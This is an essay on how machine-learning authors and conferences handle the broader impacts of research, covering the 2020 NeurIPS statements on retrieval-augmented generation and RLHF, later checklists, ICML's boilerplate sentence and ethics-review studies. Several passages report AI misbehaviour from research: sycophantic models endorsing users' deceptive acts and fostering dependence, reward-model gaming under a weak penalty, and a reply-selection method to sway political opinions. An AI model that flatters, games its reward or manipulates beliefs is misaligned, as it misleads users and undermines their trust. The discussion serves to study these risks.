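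Lewis and colleagues began their statement with the system's benefits. They said it made up fewer facts, gave people more control over its answers, and could answer medical questions if given medical documents in place of Wikipedia. They then conceded that no source is entirely accurate or free of bias. They thought people could misuse the system as they could GPT-2, to write fake news or spam or impersonate others, though "arguably to a lesser extent". They added that advanced language models might automate jobs in the coming decades. They did not mention that a much smaller generator with a search system could beat a large model, which makes more capability available to anyone with a limited budget.

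Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is now an established approach. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls it a powerful paradigm, especially for tasks that need a lot of specialist knowledge. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) covers work on kidney medicine, so the medical prediction was a good one. It also covers a benchmark for the security of RAG systems, which the 2020 statement did not discuss. Lewis and colleagues considered that a source might be wrong, but not that somebody might tamper with it.

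Lewis and colleagues could have foreseen this problem from one of their own experiments. They asked the system about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, using copies of Wikipedia from both years. With the copy from the right year, it named about 70 percent of the office-holders correctly. With the wrong copy, it correctly named 12 percent of the 2016 leaders and 4 percent of the 2018 leaders. They presented this as an advantage, because an operator can update the system without retraining it. But it also means that whoever controls the documents largely controls the answers.

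"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" compared the risks of its system with those of GPT-2. The paper came out in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, and its authors could not have known how capable the language models in such systems would soon become.

### Learning to summarize

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train OpenAI's language models to write summaries that people liked. This is the most useful of the four cases for understanding capability side effects, because the researchers wanted to make AI safer and knew that their technique was general.

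First, people read posts from the website Reddit and chose the better of two summaries. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give each summary a score that predicted these choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two summaries, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point therefore means a probability of about 73 percent. Finally, the summarizing model practised writing summaries and earned a reward for each one:

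R = r − β · log(π_new / π_old)

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the model would write that summary now and before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write summaries that scored well but that people disliked.

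Neither formula refers to summaries. Anyone who can get people to compare two outputs can use the same method for a different task.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human summaries. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

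Stiennon and colleagues opened their impact statement by calling their techniques generic and the potential implications "quite broad". They wrote that many systems optimize crude measures of what people want, as when YouTube recommends clickbait, and that learning from people's preferences might help. They expected that, in the long term, more capable systems would make mistakes that are harder to spot and more damaging, and they saw their work as a step towards reducing that risk.

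"Learning to summarize from human feedback" warns that malicious users could train a model to manipulate people's beliefs, make people dependent on the technology, or produce abuse in large quantities. Good behaviour is hard to define for tasks on which people disagree, so the paper says members of affected groups should help define it. It also warns that the Reddit posts contain offensive material, which the models could repeat, and that many jobs might disappear.

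However, they described the growth of AI capability as something that would happen anyway, and their own research as a response to it. They came closest to describing a side effect in the passage on jobs, where they acknowledged "improving the ability of machine learning algorithms" to do work that only humans could do before. That is a contribution to AI capability, but they considered only its possible effect on employment. They did not ask whether the improvement would bring forward the more capable systems that worried them, or whether other companies would feel pressure to copy it.

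"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" contained the facts needed to raise these questions. Its "Future directions" section, shortly before the impact statement, listed dialogue, translation and question answering among the tasks to which others could apply the method. The paper also showed that the method could improve results more than a tenfold increase in model size. Together, these facts suggest that a company selling a conversational system would have a strong reason to use RLHF. An author could have written this in 2020 without predicting any particular product.

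### What became of the summarization method

OpenAI soon applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than making them 100 times larger would have. The main training run for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI was already using the resulting models in products.

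Whether this counts as a large gain in capability depends on the measure. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates from OpenAI's results that RLHF raised people's ratings more than a 130-fold increase in model size would have, but notes little or no improvement on various standard language datasets. An author who looked only at those datasets could honestly have reported almost no side effect, but would have missed the gain in helpfulness, which is also a capability.

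RLHF is still important. The November 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a crucial tool for building the latest systems and describes how the field grew from it into today's wider set of training techniques. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the same sequence (human comparisons, a reward model, then reinforcement learning with a penalty) as the canonical version, alongside newer alternatives.

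This doesn't show how much the summarization paper contributed. Stiennon and colleagues built on two earlier papers that used human feedback to train summarization models, and they cite other researchers who had tried it in dialogue and translation. Nobody could have known in 2020 how soon someone else would otherwise have shown that human feedback worked well with large language models, and it is still hard to say.

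The warning about manipulation has held up well. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion. They then had a language model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With a small model that anyone can download, this raised the average change in opinion from about 6 percentage points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. The gain for leading commercial models was well under one point on average. This was a research experiment with a related technique, so it shows that the danger was real but not that malicious users have done the same.

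Stiennon and colleagues were right to warn about dependence, but they imagined only a malicious user who sets out to cause it. An ordinary company that trains on what its customers like could have the same effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. The paper concludes that these preferences give developers a reason to train models to flatter.

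This, too, was probably foreseeable. The authors knew that systems can go wrong by pursuing a crude measure of what people want, and people's approval of an answer is only a rough measure of whether the answer is good for them. They had also seen a reward model learn an unwanted preference. When an edit made a summary better and shorter, people chose the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model chose it only 62.6 percent of the time.

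### What the four statements left out

The four groups covered different harms, but none discussed competition between developers, and none asked directly whether its paper would speed up AI.

| Impact statement | Lost jobs | Speeding up AI | Competition between developers | Follow-on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | No | No | No | Expected more steerable models |
| Ho and colleagues | No | Only a general remark about amplifying impacts | No | Expected better generative models to make fakes harder to detect |
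| Lewis and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Suggested using AI against spam and misleading content |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Yes | Only as a cause of job losses | No | Listed new applications elsewhere in the paper |

Competition was already visible in 2020. In their review of earlier work, Brown and colleagues trace the growth of language models from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and then 17 billion. OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had built those four models in little more than a year, so researchers could easily have expected competitors to respond to a model with 175 billion.

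The two OpenAI papers and the paper by Ho and colleagues, who worked at a university, all left out competition. Commercial interest might explain the omission at OpenAI, since a company trying to build the most capable models has little reason to warn publicly about racing to do so, but it is a less likely explanation for a university group. NeurIPS had asked about consequences for society, and all four groups wrote mainly about harms that users might cause or suffer.

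Safety researchers could also have a principled reason not to list a capability gain as a harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* argues that developers may not adopt a safety technique if it makes a model perform worse, and calls this loss of performance an "alignment tax". On this view, a method that makes models both safer and more useful is better than one that only makes them safer, because companies will use it. Someone who held this view in 2020 could have foreseen that RLHF would make models more useful and counted that as a benefit, though researchers have since argued over whether RLHF did more harm than good.

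## Checklists and standard sentences since 2021

NeurIPS dropped its compulsory broader impact statement after one year. In March 2021 its new program chairs announced a paper checklist of yes, no or not-applicable questions, one of which was about harm to society. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which is of similar standing, later made an impact statement compulsory but gave authors a sentence they could copy. Both arrangements were still in place in 2026, and both let authors say nothing about whether their work makes AI more capable in general.

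### What NeurIPS changed

Before introducing the checklist, the NeurIPS 2021 chairs read a survey of the 2020 authors and followed a workshop on broader impacts. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs therefore included the question about society alongside questions about proofs, data, code and limitations. They built the checklist into the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions before they finished the work.

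In the 2021 template, NeurIPS no longer asked about benefits, only "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs' examples of harm were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and problems of fairness, privacy and security. They preferred a "yes" but accepted a "no" in some cases, and promised that a "no" would not be grounds for rejection. They planned to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about harms.

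An author can truthfully answer "yes" to this question by pointing to one vague sentence, because it covers only whether a discussion exists, not what it contains. Any discussion also now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit to nine pages and encouraged authors to prioritize societal impacts when using the extra room. But an author with ten pages of results could just as well fill the ninth page with another experiment, which reviewers were more likely to care about.

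### A third of the papers

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied what authors did once the section was optional. Their program searched the published 2021 papers for five phrases, such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from there to the next heading. It found a discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, or 32.9 percent. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 90 percent of papers in 2020 had at least attempted a statement.

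The drop is large, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 90 percent includes many statements with little content, so the share of papers with an informative discussion must have fallen by less. Liu and colleagues' program could also miss a discussion that used none of their phrases. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had not flagged and found no discussion in any of them, but a dozen is a small sample. If one in ten of the 1,566 did contain a discussion, the true share of papers with one would be about 40 percent, and a random dozen would still include none more than a quarter of the time.

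NeurIPS had also changed the requirement, the page limit and the question at the same time, so nobody can tell which change put authors off. The median discussion in the body of a 2021 paper had 113 words, slightly fewer than in 2020, even though writing one was now optional. Authors who chose to write a statement may have been no more interested than those who had to, or they may have been short of space.

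Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 discussions. In 84 of them (36 percent), authors discussed positive impacts, although NeurIPS had asked only about negative ones. Most of these authors set the benefits beside harms, which is sensible when deciding whether a harm is worth accepting. Only two papers claimed that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and Liu and colleagues complain that such authors gave little evidence for this.

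Authors rarely discussed what to do about the harms. They proposed a mitigation in 26 papers (11 percent) and carried one out in five (2.2 percent). One of those five groups was worried about the environmental harm of training Transformers, and its remedy was an approximation that "greatly reduces the computational requirements". This reduction is also a capability side effect, like the efficiency gains that authors praised in 2020. Another group suggested using data on human preferences to adjust AI agents before deployment, which can also increase capability, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

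### Leaving the harm to someone else

Many authors accepted that harm was possible but placed responsibility for it elsewhere. In 33 of the 231 discussions (14 percent), they wrote about malicious users, who might make deepfakes, spy on people or, in one case, develop biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues think this makes some bad outcomes seem inevitable once an ill-intentioned person has the tool, and they recommend that authors also consider harm from people who mean well. This advice is especially good for capability side effects, because the people who turn a training method into a more capable model are mostly ordinary engineers doing their jobs.

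Other authors left the matter to practitioners, the people who would apply the method to a real problem. They urged "caution" or "care" and usually gave little further guidance. This can be reasonable when the practitioner knows more about the application. A hospital, for example, knows its patients and can check whether a statistical method works equally well for all of them better than the method's inventor can. But a practitioner can only check one application, so no hospital or bank that adopts a faster training method can judge how the method affects AI as a whole.

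Some authors left the problem to future work. One group wrote that further study of uncertainty in their kind of system would be essential to minimise harm, but they had not arranged for anyone to do it. Liu and colleagues worry that writing such passages may make things worse, because authors who explain that the consequences are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly.

### When every paper adds a little

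Authors also argued that their paper raised no problems beyond those of its subfield. A paper on clustering (sorting data into groups) acknowledged that clustering in general raises issues of fairness and privacy, but its authors wrote that their research was "not expected to introduce new negative societal impact beyond what is already known".

Suppose a convincing fake video of somebody costs $1,000 to make, and fraud becomes profitable once the cost falls below $100. Every week, a different research group publishes an improvement that cuts the cost by 5 percent. After 44 papers a fake costs about $105, and after 45 it costs about $99. All 45 groups could honestly disclaim the result, like the 2020 authors who called their work only an improvement.

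The subfield argument is right that no single group could have prevented the outcome. If any one of them had stayed silent, fraud would have become profitable a week later. So an accurate statement for each paper is that it cuts the cost by 5 percent and brings the danger forward by about a week. That is nearly harmless for one paper, but readers can add up 45 small numbers to see the combined effect, which they can't do with 45 statements of "nothing new."

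In real subfields, improvements overlap, and many work only on the data their inventors tested, so some of the 45 papers would probably have contributed nothing. An author who believes this about a particular paper can say so and give the reason. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors state whether each harm is specific to their paper or common to the subfield, starting with the specific ones. They recognise that authors may fear being blamed for a whole field. Their suggestion should help with this, but authors would still need to estimate how much their own paper adds.

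### The sentence ICML supplies

By 2024 ICML required authors to end their papers with a statement of potential broader impact, outside the page limit. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML says that in many cases the consequences are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning" and need no substantial discussion. In such cases, the author may copy two standard sentences. The first says that the goal of the work is to advance the field of machine learning. The second says that the work has many potential societal consequences, but that the author feels none "must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns that the statement will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review.

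ICML's standard sentence is more honest than the one NeurIPS gave theorists in 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence. It is no more informative, since it would be true of nearly every paper at the conference. The wording is rather odd for capability side effects. An author who copies it says that the paper is meant to advance machine learning, which for many papers means making AI more capable, and then says that this needs no discussion. ICML's condition for using the sentence is close to a definition of a capability side effect.

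Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers use the standard sentence, though a computer could easily search for the exact words. For 2026, ICML decided to publish the originally submitted version of every accepted paper along with its reviews, so a researcher could check whether authors who copied the sentence replaced it after a reviewer objected. A high count would need careful interpretation, because the sentence may be an adequate answer for a narrow theorem about clustering.

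Authors also have little reason to write more. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reprints the form that ICML's reviewers completed in 2026. Reviewers were to consider how authors had dealt with the negative impact of their work, and to reward openness about it. But in judging a paper's merits, they were also to consider whether it advanced "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". An author therefore gets credit for reporting a capability gain among the results and gets no more credit for mentioning it again as a possible harm.

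### The exemption for generic methods

NeurIPS still uses its checklist and still doesn't require a separate section on impacts. In its 2025 FAQ, it told authors to consider negative impacts and discuss them wherever they liked. In 2026, it reminded people reviewing papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS has also changed its checklist question on societal impacts since 2021. It now asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and expects authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" to explain why.

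Authors print the official NeurIPS guidance beneath their answers, so the current wording appears in papers such as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026). NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but asks authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful one, such as deepfakes. They need not mention, for example, that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake models faster.

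That is a capability side effect, so the 2020 exemption for general work remains and is now more explicit. It saves hundreds of authors from writing the same useless paragraph about how neural networks can be misused. But the rule depends on how direct a harm is, not on its size. An author who cuts the cost of training all models by a third doesn't have to mention deepfakes, even though an author whose image generator draws slightly better faces should.

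ICML has a similar rule. Under its *Research Ethics*, authors are to discuss risks "directly associated" with their methods, data or applications. Risks from general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside the reasonable scope of a paper. This is fair for a use that nobody could have guessed, but less convincing for a method advertised in its own abstract as a cheaper way to train models, because that use is easy to foresee.

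These rules make it hard to tell why an author writes nothing about speeding up AI. The author may be avoiding an unwelcome thought or may be following the instructions.

### Three papers from 2026

A few recent answers show how authors use this freedom. These examples aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each kind of answer is.

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in March, presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can write their own software tools. Its "Impact Statement" section contains ICML's instructions to authors, including the sentence they may copy and the advice to think about whether more discussion is warranted. Presumably Xia and colleagues forgot to replace this text, and they may have corrected it since. The paper does report a capability gain that the statement could have discussed. Xia and colleagues used their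 data to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and its success rate on tasks that used its tools rose from about 34 percent to 40 percent in the setting where it could run and repair its code. They present this as a strength of the benchmark, which they call an effective training signal.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* introduces a way to get several different answers from a language model instead of variations on one answer. The paper answers "not applicable" to the NeurIPS question on broader impacts, explaining that the work is foundational, that any impacts would come from whatever system used it, and that it adds no new societal risks "beyond those of the underlying base models". NeurIPS defines "not applicable" as having no societal impact, which is a stronger claim than the one the paper defends.

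Their answer is more plausible than many of this type, because their own measurements partly support it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method made the answers more varied but left the chance that at least one was correct about the same. However, it did better on some other tasks, such as finding the possible readings of an ambiguous database question. They also mention that other researchers have used related mathematics during reinforcement learning to stop models from settling into a narrow set of outputs, which suggests a way the work could help somebody train a better model. The effect might be tiny, but a sentence about it would have been more useful to readers than a comparison with the base model, which repeats the subfield argument with a model in place of the subfield.

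In the third paper, *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) study AI that does AI research. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 create 555 small machine-learning research tasks and attempt them many times, then trained smaller models on about 17,000 of the better attempts. On one benchmark of research tasks, the trained models scored between 5.7 and 9.1 percent higher than before. Greater capability is the paper's stated aim, and the researchers promise "consistent and significant capability gains" in the abstract.

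Cai and colleagues answered "yes" to the checklist question on broader impacts and pointed to an appendix, which they summarised as covering positive impacts, "negative misuse risks" and mitigation. The appendix opens by describing autonomous machine-learning agents as having "significant dual-use characteristics", meaning that people can use them for good or ill. They marked the question on safeguards as not applicable because they were not releasing any high-risk models at the time.

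Cai and colleagues give a better answer than the other two, and a less thorough one would probably have been accepted. But the main issue doesn't fit well under the heading of misuse. If agents like these work well, the most likely result is that companies use them as intended and AI research goes faster, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad.

### Who wrote the answer

In 2026 an author who finds the question tedious can also have a language model answer it. There is very little evidence on how often this happens or whether the answers are worse. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* discloses that AI agents were used to edit and draft text, but not whether they drafted its answer on broader impacts. The paper disclosed more than it had to, since NeurIPS does not require authors to declare a language model that they used only for writing, editing or formatting.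 ICML also allows such use, and holds authors responsible for whatever the model writes.

A language model given only the paper will probably repeat the authors' view of their work and, like them, list efficiency as a benefit. It could also be useful if an author asked it directly who else might want the method and what for. Either way, a long, fluent statement is now weaker evidence than in 2020 that anyone thought about the matter.

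### Citing the critics

Jessica Hullman, who had criticised the mixed messages of 2020 and worked on the study by Liu and colleagues, proposed a different format in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She wants authors to discuss impacts in the related work section. They would cite what critics and ethicists have already written about similar technology, and add their own thoughts only where that literature leaves a gap.

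Hullman gives four reasons. Authors have little incentive to be frank about their own work, while critics are under less pressure to say the minimum. Authors know what happens when they fail to cite something relevant, but not how reviewers judge an impact statement. Machine-learning researchers are trained to solve technical problems, not to analyse society, so they should start with the work of people who have studied it. Finally, authors often write the related-work section early, when they might still be able to change the project, though she doubts this would make much difference in many cases.

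Priyanka Nanayakkara, who led the close reading of the 2020 statements, read a draft and pointed out that the requirement rests on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on their work before anyone uses it. Hullman partly accepts this assumption, since authors understand the details better than most critics. But she finds it contradictory to say that consequences are subtle enough to need careful thought and also expect people who have never considered them to describe them well.

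A commenter on the post predicted that citations would only produce a more harmful kind of boilerplate. Authors facing a deadline would copy the same references from one another, whatever their quality, and critics would rush to write the standard paper to cite against each popular technique. The commenter considered this worse than an empty statement, which only wastes time, because an empty citation rewards weak scholarship. The risk seems serious, given how readily authors use ready-made sentences that conferences offer. The commenter also wanted evidence before any more reform, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement, then checking a year later whether their effects differed. A year may be too short to see such effects, but a trial could show whether the requirement changes what authors write or do. Hullman thought researchers could also test her own proposal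 by comparing statements written in the two formats.

How much the proposal helps with capability side effects depends on which critics authors cite. Much of the writing on AI ethics is about privacy, bias and misinformation, which authors already mention, so a rule to cite it could improve their references and still leave out capability side effects. But researchers have also begun to measure how fast AI methods improve. A paper that introduces a cheaper training method could cite one of these estimates and report its own measured saving next to it. This would take two sentences and give readers the small number that the subfield argument leaves out.

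## What authors change when reviewers object

Authors may reconsider their judgments of their own papers when someone disagrees. Two kinds of disagreement are documented well enough to study. Reviewers at the large conferences can object to a finished paper on ethical grounds, and a panel at Stanford University questions some researchers about a project's risks before they receive its funding.

### From a flag to an ethics review

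At NeurIPS 2021, an ethics review began when a technical reviewer ticked the ethics flag, a box on the review form. The reviewer could add a reason from a list of concerns such as privacy or discrimination. The organisers then gave the paper to two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many of them from outside machine learning. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3 percent. NeurIPS (2023) counted 474 flagged papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, about 4 percent of submissions each year.

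As in 2020, the authors had already finished the research by this point. They could also see their technical scores before the ethics reviews appeared, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they had a fair idea of whether the paper would be accepted.

In the most serious cases, the NeurIPS chairs accepted a paper only on condition that the authors made particular changes. They did this for eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due, though the changes might have been manageable earlier in the project. Nobody checked whether authors who were given no conditions had followed the ethics reviewers' advice.

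Ethics review at NAACL 2021, a conference on language processing, had similar results. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) counts about 150 flagged papers and seven conditional acceptances, one of which ended in rejection. For most of the seven, the conditions included clarifying how the authors had handled research on human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

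Whether a paper got a flag depended heavily on who reviewed it. Only 8 of the 9,122 NeurIPS submissions had flags from more than one reviewer. As an experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers got flags from both.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about 26 percent and both saw none in about 35 percent. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and the chairs found these only by searching for the datasets' names. So authors are sometimes right to ignore a flag, and those who weren't flagged haven't necessarily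 done any better.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 64 of the reviews, the ethics reviewer recommended adding something to the paper, such as a discussion of misuse or more detail about the data. Reviewers recommended taking something out in only six. One wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, and another objected to a dataset of tiny images that its creators had retracted.

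Ethics reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half the reviews, and to help reduce it in about a quarter. One reviewer told the authors that they did not have to "fix" two concerns, as long as they could say how these affected the value of the model. That is a reasonable request once the experiments are finished, but authors can meet it by adding a paragraph.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. The authors who had used the retracted dataset promised to replace it, explaining that they had chosen it "simply because" an earlier paper had used it. In about a quarter of the replies, authors also mentioned the benefits of their work, sometimes to defend it.

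The public reviews probably make authors look more cooperative than they were, because the reviews of another 215 flagged papers, all rejected, are not available. Authors answered 58 percent of the reviews that Liu and colleagues could read, but only 31 percent of all the ethics reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted. Authors whose papers were likely to be rejected may have seen little point in replying. A polite promise is also easy to make to someone who has a say in whether the paper is accepted.

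### Following papers after rejection

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors do once the reviewer who objected no longer has a say. They studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Authors often submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so Nishi and colleagues compared the version the reviewer had flagged with the next public one to see whether the authors had dealt with the objection.

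Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change the title, the abstract or even the co-authors before resubmitting, so the researchers searched a public catalogue of research for several combinations of titles, surnames and distinctive terms. They found 6,618 candidates, kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

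For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change as methodological if it affected the data, models, evaluations or experimental design, and as procedural if it affected matters such as consent, data access, release or oversight. They counted it as mainly rhetorical if the authors had only reworded their claims or added to their discussion of harms and limitations.

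| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83 percent of cases, the authors did not change the methods and procedures in question. In the other 76, they made changes such as adding a safety evaluation, removing details that could identify people, or restricting access to the data.

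Whether 17 percent is low depends on how many of the flags deserved a response. A single reviewer can raise an ICLR flag by ticking a box, and at NeurIPS both ethics reviewers dismissed the concern in about a third of cases. If a third of the 446 flags were also unfounded, and none of those led to a change, then authors still changed methods or procedures in response to only about a quarter of the well-founded flags.

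Nishi and colleagues also didn't measure how often authors change their methods after an ordinary technical objection. If authors do so in 20 percent of resubmissions, they treat ethical objections much like any others, but if the figure is 60 percent, they take ethical objections less seriously. The researchers also can't tell from the documents whether the flag caused the 76 changes, since some of those authors may have been planning a new evaluation anyway. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

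The biggest gap is the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers for which Nishi and colleagues confirmed no resubmission. Some had little time to reappear, since the 2026 conference accounts for over two fifths of all the flags. Other authors may have given up for ordinary reasons, such as a student leaving. But some may have abandoned a project because a reviewer persuaded them that it was harmful, which is the largest change a flag could produce and one this method can't detect. Nobody knows how many such cases there were, but adding 200 of them to the 446 resubmissions would raise the share of authors who changed course from 17 percent to 43 percent. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect of flags for this reason.

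### Promises that did not last

Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors had or had not changed their work. They chose 11 papers with apparent changes to the research, 8 without, and 6 in which the relevant practice was already in place before the flag. During the discussion period, when reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Some of those concessions were missing from the next version of the paper.

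Nishi and colleagues think authors drop these concessions because the original reviewers lose all influence once the conference rejects the paper. The timing fits, though they don't report how many concessions were dropped. Authors who made a concession sincerely could still drop it. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or a 5. Authors who wanted a better result next time had good reason to focus on the other reviewers' complaints.

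Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and thought peer review existed "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the abstract and introduction but barely changed the methods and results, and compared review to a "coin flip". That comparison is nearly right for ethics flags, because the two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper, but it is harsh as a description of peer review in general.

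The remaining author's account is harder to classify. The team cut the part that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Yet the author called the central criticism "really about my presentation" and saw review as an editorial process that decides "what stories get seen". Three volunteers can't represent researchers in general, but this interview suggests that a large revision may have little to do with accepting an objection.

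Nishi and colleagues want conferences to make authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose any earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the disclosure without telling the other reviewers. This would keep some pressure on authors after a rejection. But even one mistaken flag would stay on a paper's record each time it is resubmitted, so authors would need an easy way to dispute it. Otherwise they would have another reason not to mention a risk that a reviewer might miss.

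### No box for capability

All this evidence concerns objections that conferences invite, and the categories they give reviewers don't cover capability side effects, such as a method making AI more capable in general. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers could choose from seven categories: discrimination, poor evaluation of data and algorithms, inappropriate applications and impact, legal compliance, privacy and security, responsible research practice, and research integrity. ICML's 2026 list was almost the same but left out poor evaluation, and ICLR has six categories. The four types of concern in Nishi and colleagues' 25 cases don't cover these side effects either: harmful applications, fairness, research practice, and privacy, security and safety.

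The closest category is inappropriate applications, for which ICML gives the example of a paper directly connected to human rights issues, such as weapons. A reviewer who thought a paper would make every language model cheaper to train would have to stretch the category's meaning to use it. The organisers might also have no suitable ethics reviewer for the paper. NeurIPS matched ethics reviewers to papers using the same categories, and 92 of the 105 reviewers had expertise in discrimination and fairness.

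Ethics reviewers sometimes came close to discussing capability side effects. One wrote that a paper on generating images, "by advancing the state of the art" in its subfield, inherited the subfield's ethical problems. Another accepted that improving the state of the art raised ethical considerations, but saw nothing unusual about the paper and no reason to reject it. Both reviewers made the subfield argument that authors also use. The ethics guidelines of the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) acknowledge the same difficulty: effects that build up over many papers are hard to attribute to one.

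Without a suitable category, the lack of a flag is no evidence that a paper has a small capability side effect. The 17 percent figure also doesn't show how authors would respond to an objection about one. They might respond less, because the usual remedies don't apply. An author can remove names from a dataset and still publish the paper, but anyone who reads about an effective training method can use it. Only publishing less, publishing later or not publishing would make much difference, and few authors would do that for a reviewer whose conference has already rejected their paper.

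### Questions before the grant

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) tries to raise objections while researchers can still act on them. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research. HAI agreed not to release each grant until the researchers had completed the review.

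Researchers attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their grant proposal. The Ethics and Society Review suggests that they describe each risk, give a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific way of applying that principle in their project. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only the ones it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each forwarded proposal, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their level of concern from 1 to 5.

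The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers have to respond. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the original statement. Finally, the panel sends its recommendation to HAI, which keeps the right to decide.

Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement that applicants say how they would reduce risks because, in early statements, applicants named possible problems and then argued that they were unlikely. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could the fact that grant proposals are written to persuade. The requirement is a clever remedy in either case, because applicants can't meet it just by saying that the risks are small.

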